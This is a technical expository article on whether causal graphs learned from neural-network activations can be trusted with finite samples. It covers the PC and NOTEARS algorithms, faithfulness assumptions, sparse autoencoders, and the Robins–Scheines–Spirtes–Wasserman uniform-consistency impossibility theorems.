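# Can causal graphs inferred from a neural network's recorded activations be trusted with finite data?

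## What it means to infer a causal graph from activations

Causal discovery is the branch of statistics that tries to infer cause and effect from data in which nobody intervened. It is mostly used in fields such as genomics, ecology and epidemiology, where experiments are often too expensive or impossible. Some researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the study of how neural networks compute their outputs, now apply its algorithms to the activations of language models.

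A researcher feeds a model a few thousand prompts, records the numbers that its internal parts produce on each prompt, and gives the resulting table to a structure-learning algorithm, which returns a diagram of arrows between the parts. The researcher reads an arrow from part A to part B as "A drives B", and the whole diagram as an account of what produces the model's output.

Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026), in *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, inferred causal graphs from the activations of GPT-2 Medium, a small language model with 24 layers. They recorded activations at layer 12 on 300 questions from each of three reasoning benchmarks, then learned one graph per benchmark over 64 internal features. The graphs have between 226 and 260 arrows each, and the researchers describe them as "learned causal dependencies between concepts". Sixty-four features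 make 2,016 pairs, and for each pair the researchers had to infer from 300 questions whether there is an arrow and which way it points.

More data would help, but Robins, Scheines, Spirtes and Wasserman proved in 2003 that under the usual assumptions of causal discovery, no sample size guarantees a nearly correct answer. How this result applies to a neural network depends on what the graph's nodes and arrows represent and which assumptions the algorithm needs.

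### Activations, components and circuits

Most current language models are transformers. A transformer splits its input text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and turns each token into a vector called its embedding. A stack of layers then processes these vectors. In each layer, attention heads move information between token positions, and a block of neurons called the MLP processes each position separately.

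Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, describe how the layers connect. At each position the model keeps a running sum, the residual stream, which starts as the embedding. Every layer takes its input from this sum through a linear map, computes something, and adds the result back. After ℓ layers the stream is therefore

r_ℓ = (embedding) + (output of layer 1) + … + (output of layer ℓ).

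Nothing automatically erases the outputs that earlier layers add to a transformer's residual stream, so layer 20 can use layer 3's output directly. A causal graph of a transformer could therefore have an arrow from almost any component to almost any later one. A sparse graph is a claim about which of these possible connections matter.

An *activation* is the number or vector that one part of the network produces on a given input. A *component* is any internal part that someone uses as a node of a graph, such as a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer's output. The user chooses the granularity, as *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) points out. A *circuit* is a subgraph of these components that is hypothesised to carry out a particular behaviour, such as completing a sentence with the right name.

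Single neurons make awkward nodes, because one neuron often responds to several unrelated things. Many researchers therefore use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small auxiliary network that rewrites an activation vector h as a combination of learned directions, few of them active at once. Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, write it as

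z = σ(W_enc h + b_enc),  ĥ = W_dec z + b_dec,

where σ is a nonlinear function. Training pushes the reconstruction ĥ towards h while keeping most entries of z at or near zero. Each entry of z is an *SAE feature*. For GPT-2 small, Yin and colleagues used autoencoders that expand a vector of 768 numbers into 32,768 features, one of which responds to words about hunger and thirst. Meherab and colleagues trained a much smaller one, with 256 features, of which exactly 13 are active on any question. The reconstruction is never perfect, and whatever the features miss stays in the residual stream, where later layers can still use it.

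### Causal graphs and the independences they imply

A *causal graph* is a directed graph without cycles in which an arrow X → Y means that X directly influences Y, relative to the variables included. According to Glymour, Zhang and Spirtes (2019), in *Review of Causal Discovery Methods Based on Graphical Models*, the arrow means that if an experimenter holds every other variable in the graph fixed, forcing X to vary makes Y vary, but forcing Y to vary does not affect X. The choice of variables matters a good deal in a network. If an attention head A affects a neuron C only through a neuron B, the correct graph of all three is A → B → C, and the correct graph of A and C alone is A → C.

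Without experiments, the evidence for an arrow has to come from patterns of dependence. Two variables are independent if the value of one is no help in predicting the other. They are conditionally independent given a third if any such help disappears once the third is known. When the relations are linear and the noise Gaussian, this comes down to a partial correlation, the correlation that remains between X and Y after regressing both on Z:

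ρ(X,Y | Z) = (ρ_XY − ρ_XZ ρ_YZ) / √((1 − ρ_XZ²)(1 − ρ_YZ²)).

Three variables in a row, X, Z and Y, can form a chain, a fork or a collider. Suppose Z has a correlation of 0.6 with both X and Y.

| Arrangement | Correlation of X and Y | Partial correlation given Z |
|---|---|---|
| Chain, X → Z → Y | 0.36 | 0 |
| Fork, X ← Z → Y | 0.36 | 0 |
| Collider, X → Z ← Y | 0 | −0.56 |

In the chain and the fork, all the dependence between X and Y runs through Z, so conditioning on Z removes it. In the collider, X and Y are independent causes of Z, and conditioning on Z makes them dependent. For example, if Z is high although X is low, Y is probably high.

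*D-separation* extends this to graphs of any size. A path between two variables can follow arrows in either direction. Conditioning on a set of variables S blocks a path if the path contains a non-collider in S, or a collider that is not in S and has no descendants in S. S d-separates X and Y if it blocks every path between them.

The *Markov condition* connects a causal graph to data. Under this condition, each variable is independent of its non-descendants given its parents, so if S d-separates two variables, they are independent given S. Spirtes and Zhang (2014), in *A Uniformly Consistent Estimator of Causal Effects under the k-Triangle-Faithfulness Assumption*, assume the condition only for graphs without a *hidden common cause*, meaning a variable outside the graph that influences two variables in it. Hidden common causes can easily arise in a transformer, because any head omitted from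 the graph can write to the residual stream, and two components in the graph can both read what it wrote.

The table's rows for the chain and the fork are identical, and a row for the reversed chain X ← Z ← Y would match them. Independence tests therefore cannot distinguish these three graphs, even with infinite data. The graphs form a *Markov equivalence class*, a set of causal graphs that imply the same conditional independences. Two graphs belong to the same class exactly when they connect the same pairs of variables and have the same colliders among triples whose outer variables are not connected to each other. Many discovery algorithms try to identify only the class, and leave an edge undirected when its direction differs between graphs in the class.

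### Faithfulness, in two unrelated senses

The Markov condition lets one predict independences from a causal graph. Inferring the graph from independences also requires *faithfulness*, the assumption that the only conditional independences in the data are those the graph implies. *Since Faithfulness Fails* (Olko, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) combines the two conditions by stating that two variables are independent given a set of variables S if and only if S d-separates them.

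Faithfulness fails when two causal paths cancel. Suppose X influences Z by Z = 2X + e₁, and X and Z both influence Y by Y = 2X − Z + e₂, where X, e₁ and e₂ are independent. Substituting for Z gives Y = e₂ − e₁, so X and Y are independent even though X is a direct cause of Y.

This kind of cancellation may well happen in transformers. Elhage and colleagues saw hints that some heads and neurons clear space in the residual stream by reading what an earlier layer wrote and adding its negative. The textbook defence of faithfulness is that exact cancellation needs a coincidence in the coefficients, so unfaithful distributions have measure zero among those a graph allows. Olko and colleagues accept this but add that a dependence can be arbitrarily weak without being zero, and that tests on a finite sample will then fail to detect it.

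Interpretability researchers also use the word "faithfulness" for something else. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) defines it as the degree to which a circuit replicates the full model's performance. Researchers measure it by disabling everything outside the circuit and checking how much of the behaviour remains. Miller and colleagues found that the scores change a lot with seemingly minor choices about how to disable those parts. It is best to call this quantity *circuit faithfulness* and reserve "faithfulness" for the statistical assumption, because a circuit can score well when the activations violate that assumption and score badly when they satisfy it.

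### The PC algorithm on four variables

The PC algorithm, named after the first initials of Peter Spirtes and Clark Glymour, is the most direct example of using these assumptions to infer a causal graph from data. It relies on the fact that, if the Markov condition and faithfulness hold and there are no hidden common causes, an edge joins two variables exactly when no set of the other variables makes them independent.

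Glymour and colleagues demonstrate the algorithm on a graph with four variables, X → Z ← Y and Z → W. In a network, X and Y might be the outputs of two early attention heads, Z a feature that depends on both, and W a later feature that depends on Z. The algorithm takes only the recorded values as input.

1. Join every pair of variables by an undirected edge. With four variables that makes six edges.
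2. Test each pair for independence with no conditioning. X and Y pass the test, so delete the edge X–Y.
3. Test each remaining pair given one neighbouring variable. X and W are independent given Z, and so are Y and W. Delete X–W and Y–W, which leaves X–Z, Y–Z and Z–W.
4. Go on to larger conditioning sets. Here no further pair becomes independent.
5. Look for colliders. X and Y both touch Z but not each other, and they came out independent without conditioning on Z. In a chain or a fork that could not have happened, so orient the edges as X → Z ← Y.
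6. Propagate the directions. If the last edge ran W → Z, then X, Z and W would form another collider, and X and W would not have become independent given Z. So the edge runs Z → W.

In this example, the algorithm recovers the true graph completely because of the collider. Without Y, only the chain X → Z → W would remain, and the algorithm could not determine the direction of either edge.

PC is computationally feasible because it searches only subsets of neighbouring variables. SGS, an older, related algorithm, searches all subsets of the other variables for each pair, which for 64 features means up to 2⁶² subsets per pair. According to Glymour and colleagues, PC can handle tens of thousands of variables if the graph is sparse and the tests are quick to compute.

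Suppose PC is run on the example with the cancelling paths, where the true arrows are X → Z, X → Y and Z → Y. X and Y are independent, so the algorithm deletes the edge between them in the first round of tests. Z is still connected to both, and X and Y were independent without conditioning on Z, so the algorithm orients the remaining edges as a collider, X → Z ← Y. The resulting graph is missing X → Y and reverses Z → Y. Every test result was correct, so the error comes entirely from the faithfulness assumption.

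The tests also make errors with finite data. An estimated partial correlation is almost never exactly zero, so the test has to treat values below some cut-off as zero. A real but weak dependence below the cut-off has the same effect on the output as an exact cancellation, and mistakenly deleting an edge early on can reverse arrows later. As the sample size grows, PC converges to the right Markov equivalence class for any fixed true distribution that meets the assumptions. Glymour and colleagues note that this consistency is in general only "pointwise", so it gives no error probabilities at any finite sample size.

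### Scores, continuous optimisation and regression

PC is a constraint-based method, meaning it relies on independence tests. Score-based methods instead score each candidate graph on how well it fits the data, minus a penalty for complexity, and look for the graph with the best score. Checking every graph is feasible only for small problems, since four variables allow 543 directed graphs without cycles and ten allow more than 10¹⁸. Greedy Equivalence Search avoids this by starting with no edges and adding whichever edge most improves the score until no addition helps, then removing edges by the same rule.

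Zheng, Aragam and colleagues (2018), in *DAGs with NO TEARS*, found a way around the search. Their method, NOTEARS, puts the strengths of all possible arrows among d variables into a matrix W, and chooses W to minimise

(1/2n) ‖X − XW‖² + λ‖W‖₁, subject to tr(e^(W∘W)) − d = 0.

The first term measures how poorly a linear combination of the other variables predicts each variable's n recorded values. The second pushes weak arrows to zero. The constraint rules out cycles. W∘W squares every entry, the diagonal of its k-th power adds up the weights of all round trips of length k, and the exponential sums over every k, so the trace equals d only if there are no round trips. Because the constraint is smooth, gradient-based optimisation can handle it. *DAGMA* (Bello, Aragam and Ravikumar, 2022) instead constrains −log det(sI − W∘W) + d log s to be zero, which also holds only for graphs without cycles,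 and its method runs about ten times faster. Meherab and colleagues attribute their penalty to DAGMA, but the formula they give is the one from NOTEARS.

These methods replace faithfulness with other assumptions. According to Yin and colleagues, a strict reading of such a linear model requires no hidden common causes, truly linear relations, and noise that is either non-Gaussian or Gaussian with equal variance throughout. There is also reason to be wary of the methods' results on simulated data. *Beware of the Simulated DAG!* (Reisach, Seiler and Weichwald, 2021) showed that in typical simulations the variance of the variables grows along the causal order, and that a simple baseline exploiting this pattern matches the performance of some continuous methods. On standardised data, the same methods failed to find even the right equivalence class.

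Inferring a causal graph is simpler in a neural network because its designers fixed the order of computation. Later layers cannot influence earlier ones within a single pass over a token sequence, so the direction of any arrow between layers is already known. CircuitLasso, a method by Yin and colleagues, regresses each component on the components before it, with an ℓ1 penalty that sets most coefficients to zero, and draws an arrow for every coefficient that remains nonzero. They call the result a "dependency skeleton" and warn against taking its weights as exact causal effects.

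Meherab and colleagues cannot use the order of computation to direct the arrows in their graph, because all 64 features come from layer 12 and the autoencoder computes them in parallel from one vector. No feature is an input to another, so the arrows' directions come from the fit alone.

### Three ways to obtain a graph of a network

Recorded activations are only one source of such graphs. They are *observational data* because they are recorded while the network runs normally. Besides PC, NOTEARS and layer-by-layer regression, some methods infer causal relations across the tokens of a text. For example, *LLM Interpretability with Identifiable Temporal-Instantaneous Representation* (2025) models activations as generated by hidden concepts that influence one another both at the same token and from earlier tokens to later ones.

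Most work on circuits relies on interventions instead. The basic operation is *activation patching*, which replaces a component's activation with another value, lets the rest of the computation proceed, and measures what changes downstream. The replacement usually comes from a run on an altered prompt (*Understanding AI from the Inside*, 2026). ACDC, the algorithm from *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (2023), patches the edges of the network's computation graph one at a time. It removes the edges with the smallest measured effect on the output and keeps the rest as the circuit (*Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, 2026). Each arrow in such a graph is based on the result of an experiment, so drawing it doesn't require assuming faithfulness.

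One can also read a graph off the weights, without running the network on any data. Because the residual stream is a sum, multiplying the output weights of one layer by the input weights of a later one gives what Elhage and colleagues call "virtual weights", which describe how strongly the later layer picks up the earlier layer's output. Laptev and colleagues (2025) similarly built graphs of SAE features from the autoencoders' decoder weights. A matrix product has no sampling error, but a large weight between two components doesn't establish that one influences the other on any actual text. And when a model packs more features into a vector than the vector has dimensions, their directions overlap. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) gives a preliminary argument from toy models that the weights between such features reflect both the circuit's logic and these accidental overlaps.

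The 2003 theorem is about graphs inferred from observational data, so the graphs it puts in doubt are those inferred from recorded activations. Their advantage is that they take less computation than patching. Patching edges one at a time needs a fresh run of the model for every candidate edge, and two adjacent layers with 32,768 SAE features each have about a billion candidates. Gradient-based approximations to patching reduce the computation but still need backward passes through the model. A regression on recorded activations needs only one forward pass per prompt, and Yin and colleagues fitted their graph of GPT-2 small to 8,551 sentences.

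## The proof that no sample size is always enough

A researcher who doubts a graph inferred from recorded activations can easily record more of them. Whether more data will help is an old question in statistics. The common view was that nobody could reliably estimate a causal effect from observational data without measuring every confounding variable and knowing the order of events. In the early 1990s, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, and also Pearl and Verma, described procedures that required neither and, given faithfulness, converged on the right answer as the sample grew. Robins, Scheines and colleagues reconciled the two positions in *Uniform consistency in causal inference* (2003). They showed that the procedures do converge, but that for every sample size there are cases in which they are badly wrong, so nobody can say in advance how much data they need.

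### Pointwise and uniform consistency

The paper's main results concern tests of a single causal effect, θ. If X takes the values 0 and 1, θ is the change in the mean of Y when an experimenter sets X to 1 instead of 0. A test φ_n reads n independent observations and returns one of three answers:

- 0, meaning that θ equals some stated value θ₀, usually zero
- 1, meaning that θ differs from θ₀
- 2, meaning "no decision"

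Causal discovery needs the third answer, "no decision", which most statistical tests lack. If all one knows is that X and Y are correlated, X → Y and Y → X fit equally well, and a sensible procedure returns "no decision". This answer never counts as an error, so a test that always returned it would never be wrong. Robins and colleagues therefore consider only *nontrivial* tests, which settle on a definite answer for at least one of the allowed distributions.

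Write Pⁿ for probabilities when the n observations come from the distribution P. A test is *pointwise consistent* if

for every P with θ = θ₀, Pⁿ(φ_n = 1) → 0, and
for every P with θ ≠ θ₀, Pⁿ(φ_n = 0) → 0.

It is *uniformly consistent* if

sup over all P with θ = θ₀ of Pⁿ(φ_n = 1) → 0, and
for every δ > 0, sup over all P with |θ − θ₀| ≥ δ of Pⁿ(φ_n = 0) → 0.

The difference is the supremum ("sup"), which is the worst error probability over all allowed distributions at a given n. The δ allows a test to miss effects too small to matter. Suppose a researcher wants an error probability below 5%. With a uniformly consistent test, some sample size achieves this for every allowed distribution, so the researcher can work it out beforehand. With a test that is only pointwise consistent, the required sample size depends on the true distribution, which is what the researcher is trying to find out. Zhang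 concludes in *Error probabilities for inference of causal directions* that under the Markov condition and faithfulness, a researcher without substantial background knowledge cannot choose a finite sample size that controls the worst-case error.

Pointwise consistency is thus a weak reason to choose an algorithm. Kugler, Henckel and Weichwald (2026) argue in *Causal discovery needs explicit epistemic standards* that pointwise consistency is fairly easy to achieve and doesn't prevent poor results on finite samples.

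### A large effect that the data hide

The first example in the 2003 paper has three normal variables, each scaled to have variance 1:

Z = ε_Z,  X = aZ + ε_X,  Y = bX + cZ + ε_Y.

Robins and colleagues let X be the number of cigarettes someone smokes in a year, Y a later measure of disease, and Z all their potential common causes. The same equations could describe part of a neural network, with X and Y as two components that both receive the output of an attention head Z, which the researcher left out of the graph. In both cases, the data contain only X and Y.

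The effect of X on Y is b. The term bX contributes b to the covariance of X and Y, and the term cZ contributes c times the covariance of X and Z, which is a. So

cov(X,Y) = b + ac.

If b = 0.72, a = 0.9 and c = −0.8, the covariance is 0.72 − 0.72 = 0. An experimenter who raised X by one standard deviation would see Y rise by 0.72 standard deviations, even though X and Y are unrelated in the recorded data.

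Faithfulness excludes only the exact cancellation. If c is −0.79, the correlation is 0.009 and the distribution is faithful. To detect a small correlation ρ with 80% power, a test at the 5% level needs about (1.96 + 0.84)²/ρ² samples, or about 97,000 for ρ = 0.009.

| c | Effect of X on Y | Correlation of X and Y | Samples needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.7 | 0.72 | 0.09 | about 970 |
| −0.79 | 0.72 | 0.009 | about 97,000 |
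| −0.799 | 0.72 | 0.0009 | about 9.7 million |
| −0.8 | 0.72 | 0 | no number is enough |

Each of the first three rows has a finite sample size that works, which is all that pointwise consistency requires. No single sample size works for every row one could add, because c can always move closer to −0.8 while the distribution stays faithful and the effect stays just as large.

Even a detectable correlation between X and Y would not have shown that X causes Y. Suppose the researcher knows that Z comes before X and X before Y. There are eight possible graphs, since each of the three arrows can be present or absent. Under faithfulness, X and Y are dependent in five of them and independent in the other three. None of those three has an arrow from X to Y, so independence implies that X doesn't cause Y. Dependence doesn't show whether X causes Y, because four of the five graphs have that arrow and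 one doesn't.

Robins and colleagues turn this reasoning into a test. It measures the association between X and Y, returns "no effect" if the association is smaller than √(log n / n), and otherwise returns "no decision". The cut-off shrinks as n grows, so any fixed nonzero association eventually exceeds it. But it shrinks more slowly than the sampling error, so the measured association between independent variables keeps falling below it. The test is therefore pointwise consistent.

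In the example with c = −0.79, the cut-off at 10,000 samples is 0.030, and the test wrongly returns "no effect" about 98% of the time. The cut-off only falls below the true correlation at about 147,000 samples. If c takes its worst value at each sample size, the probability of a wrong "no effect" rises with more data, from about 97% at 100 samples to 99.8% at 10,000.

### Why no cleverer test escapes

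Theorem 1 of the paper shows that no test of any kind, including Bayesian tests and those that compare scores, would succeed where this one fails. The theorem covers the case in which X and Y are binary, the order Z, X, Y is known, and Z is hidden. Under the Markov condition and faithfulness, pointwise consistent tests of θ = 0 exist, but uniformly consistent ones do not.

The proof is by contradiction, starting from the assumption that a nontrivial, uniformly consistent test exists. Because the test is nontrivial, it settles on a definite answer for some distribution P.

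Suppose first that the test settles on "there is an effect". X and Y are dependent, because P is faithful and X causes Y. We can construct a second distribution in which X has no effect on Y and Z produces all of this dependence. Let Z have four values, one for each combination of X and Y, and let it determine both. The recorded pairs have the same distribution as before, so the test again settles on "there is an effect", which is now wrong.

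Now suppose that the test settles on "no effect" for a P in which X and Y are independent. This case needs a distribution that looks the same but has a large effect. A version of the paper's construction with two fair coins shows how it works:

1. Let X and Y be independent, each 0 or 1 with probability one half.
2. Let the hidden Z be 0 in almost all the cases where X = 1 and Y = 0, and 1 in almost all the others. About three quarters of cases then have Z = 1.
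3. Read the result in causal order, with Z first, then X, then Y. Where Z = 0, Y is 0 whatever X is. Where Z = 1, the probability that Y = 1 is about one half if X = 0 and nearly one if X = 1.
4. Setting X to 1 instead of 0 therefore raises the probability that Y = 1 by about 0.75 × 0.5, or 37 percentage points.

X has no effect on Y when Z = 0, and nearly all of those cases have X = 1. They lower the frequency of Y = 1 among cases with X = 1 by exactly enough to hide X's effect on Y, so the recorded values of X and Y look like flips of two unrelated coins.

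The assumptions exclude this distribution because it is unfaithful, so the last step of the proof is to change it slightly. Faithful distributions lie arbitrarily close to every unfaithful one, and a small enough change leaves the effect almost as large. Closeness here is measured by total variation distance, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event. For any n and any ε, there is a faithful distribution whose samples of size n are within ε of the samples from P. Any test must then return "no effect" with nearly the same probability in both cases, although the effect is large in one of them. The worst-case error therefore tends to one instead of zero, which contradicts uniform consistency.

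(There is one remaining case, where the test answers "no effect" although X and Y are dependent because of Z. The proof handles it like the first, by constructing a distribution in which the same dependence comes from an effect of X on Y.)

In the linear example, the total variation distance between n pairs with a small correlation ρ and n uncorrelated pairs is at most about ρ√n/2. With c = −0.799 and 10,000 pairs, this bound is about 0.045. So any method that reports "no effect" for 95% of samples when X and Y are unrelated will also report it for at least 90% of samples here, even though the effect is 0.72.

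Theorem 2 extends the result to procedures that infer the presence of an arrow. In its setting, three variables have the known order A, B, C, and there may be hidden common causes of A and C and of B and C. If every pair is dependent, and A and C are the only pair that becomes independent given the third variable, then faithfulness implies that B causes C. The test is again pointwise consistent but not uniformly consistent. Wasserman, one of the paper's four authors, sharply criticizes this kind of inference in the undated course notes *Causal Inference*. In a similar example there, the same reasoning also implies that "there are no confounding variables in the Universe", which Wasserman takes as a hint that something is wrong.

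### Estimates and confidence intervals

Theorem 3 shows that estimating the size of the effect has the same problem as seeking a yes-or-no answer. Robins and colleagues again allow an estimator to abstain, this time by returning the whole real line. Pointwise consistent estimators of this kind exist, but none is uniformly consistent when Z is hidden.

The problem is worse for confidence intervals because their requirement is already uniform. A 95% confidence interval must contain the true value at least 95% of the time for every allowed distribution. A useful interval should also exclude wrong values once the sample is large enough, at least for some distributions. Theorem 4 states that no interval for θ does both when there may be a hidden common cause, because answering "no effect" whenever such an interval contained zero would be a uniformly consistent test. In the linear example, an interval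 computed from uncorrelated data would have to include 0, 0.72 and every other value of b that some choice of a and c can offset. Wasserman goes further in his notes, writing that the only valid interval is the entire real line.

### Unknown order without hidden causes

So far the problem has come from a hidden variable. Theorem 5 shows that it also arises when every variable is recorded but their order is unknown. The example is the graph Glymour and colleagues use to demonstrate the PC algorithm, X → Z ← Y and Z → W. Under faithfulness, no other graph has the same conditional independences, so the effect of Z on W can be identified.

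A linear version, in the style of Zhang and Spirtes (2012), in *Strong Faithfulness and Uniform Consistency in Causal Inference*, shows what goes wrong. Give each of the three arrows a coefficient of 0.6, with every variable scaled to variance 1. Then consider a different system, in which W comes before Z:

W = 0.36X + 0.36Y + noise,
Z = 0.518X + 0.518Y + 0.227W + noise.

Up to rounding, this system produces the same correlations as the first. But Z now has no effect on W, whereas in the first system the effect is 0.6. The second system is unfaithful because X and W are independent given Z even though X directly influences W. Changing 0.227 to 0.23 makes it faithful. The partial correlation of X and W given Z is then −0.004, and a test at the 5% level needs about 460,000 samples to detect it with 80% power.

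With fewer samples, PC will usually return the first graph. It then gets three of the five true arrows wrong, omitting X → W and Y → W and reversing W → Z. As before, however large the sample, a coefficient close enough to the exact cancellation will usually produce the same errors. By Theorem 5, there is no uniformly consistent test of whether the effect of Z on W equals a given nonzero value, no uniformly consistent estimator of the effect, and no consistent confidence interval.

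Testing whether an effect is zero is an exception. If two variables have no hidden common cause and their order is unknown, a test for correlation is also a uniformly consistent test of whether either affects the other, because under faithfulness, no correlation implies no effect. If they are correlated, the data cannot establish which is the cause.

These examples also explain Spirtes and Zhang's summary of the 2003 paper, that under the Markov condition and faithfulness, Markov equivalence classes have no uniformly consistent estimator, even without hidden common causes. The two four-variable graphs belong to different classes, but at any sample size they have faithful distributions whose samples are within ε of each other. An algorithm that has to name a class therefore gives each answer with nearly the same probability under both distributions, so under one of them it is wrong with probability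 at least (1 − ε)/2, or nearly one half.

A simpler argument also shows that no algorithm can always find the exact class. Two variables joined by an arrow with a coefficient of 0.001 are practically indistinguishable from two variables with no arrow. Missing that arrow would be harmless because the effect is negligible. In the four-variable example, however, the algorithm reports an effect of 0.6 where there is none and misses two direct effects of 0.36.

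Other assumptions have similar problems. Some algorithms use non-Gaussian noise or nonlinear relations to determine the direction of arrows, so they can distinguish graphs within a Markov equivalence class. *Causal Discovery beyond Conditional Independence* (2026) points out that noise can be nearly Gaussian and a nonlinear relation nearly linear, and the sample may then be too small to tell the graphs apart. If faithfulness is dropped without replacing it, no algorithm is even pointwise consistent, according to *On Learning Causal Structures from Non-Experimental Data without Any Faithfulness Assumption* (2018), because converging to the truth for one causal model means failing to do so for another.

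### Measuring more variables

Theorem 6 shows that, in linear models with normal noise, recording more variables doesn't solve the problem of hidden common causes as long as one remains possible. For any two variables B and C, and any set of other measured variables, no nontrivial test of whether the effect of B on C has a given value is uniformly consistent.

The proof uses the same formula as the first example. It starts with a graph that reproduces all the measured correlations, in which the arrow from B to C has coefficient z′. It then adds a hidden variable A that influences B with coefficient x and C with coefficient y, and changes the coefficient from B to C to any nonzero z. Every formula for a correlation between measured variables now contains z + xy where it used to contain z′. If x and y make z + xy almost equal to z′, all the correlations stay almost the same, so one hidden variable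 is enough to disguise the effect of B on C, however many variables there are.

For a graph of 64 features, recording another thousand would help only if the researcher could then rule out an unrecorded common cause. Adding features doesn't guarantee this, though the extra features may be useful for other reasons.

### What the theorems leave possible

The theorems do not apply to tests for association. Robins and colleagues prove that uniformly consistent tests exist for measures of association between X and Y, and Zhang and Spirtes note the same for correlations and partial correlations in normal data. A researcher can therefore choose a sample size large enough to establish that two components' activations are correlated to a given degree, but has no such guarantee when inferring cause from correlation.

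A sample size chosen in advance can also be enough when the causal order is known and every confounder is measured. If Z in the first example is recorded, has finitely many levels, and all the conditional probabilities are well defined (the paper's "full Markov support"), Theorem 1 provides a uniformly consistent test that doesn't need faithfulness. The test estimates the probability of every combination of X, Y and Z, then computes the effect from those estimates. Each combination must occur often enough. If X is almost never 1, a sample of a size chosen in advance may contain no such case, so Wasserman's notes on experiments require the probability of X = 1 to stay above some fixed minimum. If Z is continuous or has very many levels, the guarantee requires further assumptions, such as smoothness.

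Experiments avoid the problem. Assigning X at random removes the arrow from Z to X, so the observed association between X and Y equals the causal effect. Uniformly consistent tests exist for that association. In the linear example with c = −0.79, randomising X while keeping its variance at 1 gives a correlation between X and Y of about 0.51. About 30 samples then give 80% power, compared with 97,000 without the experiment.

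Robins and colleagues list three options for researchers who have only observational data, and call each controversial: measuring as many confounders as possible, calculating how much a given amount of hidden confounding would change the conclusions, or continuing with methods that meet a weaker standard than uniform consistency. They extend their negative conclusion to stepwise regression and to any method of variable selection that discards variables whose effects look small in the data. Many methods that prune a graph of components by regression fit this description.

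A more recent approach controls only false positives. Jahn, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) modified the PC algorithm to mark some orientations as ambiguous in *Causal Discovery with False Positive Error Control*. For linear models with normal noise and no hidden common causes, they proved that the modified algorithm's expected false discovery rate is at most (Δ + 1)α + p, where Δ is the largest number of neighbours that any variable has, α is the significance level, and p bounds the probability that a preliminary step misses a needed edge. The guarantee holds for finite samples and requires only a very weak form of faithfulness.

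Jahn and colleagues count a claim as a false discovery if it implies a dependence that the true graph does not. In the four-variable example, the wrong graph has Z → W where the true graph has W → Z. The wrong graph implies fewer dependences than the true one, so its false discovery rate is zero. But changing Z would not change W, so a researcher who wants to know which component to intervene on would regard that arrow as an error.

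### The Bayesian dispute

These theorems all concern worst cases, which may be rare. In the linear example, b + ac must be within roughly 1/√n of zero to fool a test with n samples. If a, b and c are drawn from a smooth distribution, the probability of this shrinks towards zero as n grows.

Robins and colleagues set out this reply in Bayesian terms. They assign each of the eight graphs a fixed positive prior probability and the parameters of each graph a smooth prior density. The distributions that combine a large effect with almost no visible association then have less and less prior probability as n increases. When X and Y are independent, the posterior odds that X causes Y go to zero, so the Bayesian correctly concludes that there is no effect. This guarantee is weaker than uniform consistency because it averages over the possible distributions instead of covering each of them, but it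 may be all a researcher wants.

But the prior probability of no confounding may be tiny. Suppose only two graphs are possible, one with no arrows and one with all three, and that every correlation between −1 and 1 is equally likely under the second. If 10,000 samples show a correlation of zero, they favour the empty graph by about 80 to 1, because the full graph gives such a small correlation only if the two paths happen to cancel. If the two graphs had equal prior probabilities, X is then very unlikely to affect Y. But if the empty graph had a prior probability of only 1 in 1,000, the full graph is still about 12 times as probable. The strength of the evidence grows in proportion to √n, so even a million samples would only bring the odds close to even.

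In 1999, Robins and Wasserman proved a general version of this in *The Impossibility of Inferring Causation from Association without Background Knowledge*. Earlier convergence results had implicitly assumed that the probability of "no unmeasured common causes" is positive and not small relative to the sample size. If it is small relative to the sample size, the data alone do not identify causal relationships, even under faithfulness. They argue that this is the realistic case in epidemiology, econometrics and the social sciences, where there are so many potential common causes that it would be very surprising if none influenced both X and Y. They conclude that observational studies can never reliably rule small causal effects in or out, and that even a fairly large association doesn't justify a causal conclusion without knowledge of the subject.

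Glymour, Spirtes and Richardson replied in the same volume, in a chapter with almost the same title but defending the "possibility" of such inferences. Spirtes then wrote the 2003 paper with Robins, Wasserman and Scheines. They didn't conclude that either side was right, and said that which priors are more reasonable depends on knowledge of the subject matter.

Both sides accept the theorems. They disagree about how likely it is that the system under study has no hidden variable influencing both X and Y, and about whether its coefficients resemble draws from a smooth distribution, which would make a near-cancellation a coincidence. Neither judgement can be assumed to hold for a neural network because it holds in epidemiology. Training sets a network's coefficients and may favour cancellation. For example, some attention heads appear to remove what earlier layers added.

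## Stronger and weaker versions of the faithfulness assumption

The 2003 proofs all rely on dependences that are too weak to detect but not exactly zero, so faithfulness doesn't exclude them. One response is to assume that every dependence has at least some minimum strength. Another is to adopt an assumption weaker than faithfulness and let the algorithm leave more questions unanswered. The most elaborate proposals combine the two.

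### A minimum size for every dependence

Zhang and Spirtes call a normal distribution *λ-strong-faithful* to a graph if, for every pair of variables a and b and every set C of other variables,

C does not d-separate a and b ⟺ |ρ(a,b | C)| > λ,

where λ is a fixed number between 0 and 1. Together with the Markov condition, this makes every partial correlation either exactly zero or larger than λ in absolute value. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary faithfulness.

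They proved that for any λ above zero, every Markov equivalence class has a uniformly consistent test, which never needs to answer "no decision". The test is a combination of ordinary tests of partial correlations:

1. List all the partial correlations. Four variables have 24, because there are six pairs and four possible conditioning sets for each pair.
2. Work out which of them the equivalence class implies are zero.
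3. Estimate each one from the data and treat it as zero if the estimate is below a cut-off, for example λ/2.
4. Accept the class if the zeros and nonzeros match it exactly.

The test can go wrong only if at least one estimate is off by about λ/2 or more. After a standard transformation, the sampling error of a partial correlation estimated from n samples is about 1/√n whatever its true value, so a researcher can calculate how many samples are enough. With four variables, about 3,800 samples keep the probability of any error below 5% when λ = 0.1, and about 380,000 do so when λ = 0.01.

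Zhang and Spirtes note that the proof also covers FCI, a relative of the PC algorithm that allows for hidden common causes. In the smoking example, an effect of 0.72 produced a correlation of only 0.009, which strong faithfulness with λ = 0.01 rules out by assumption.

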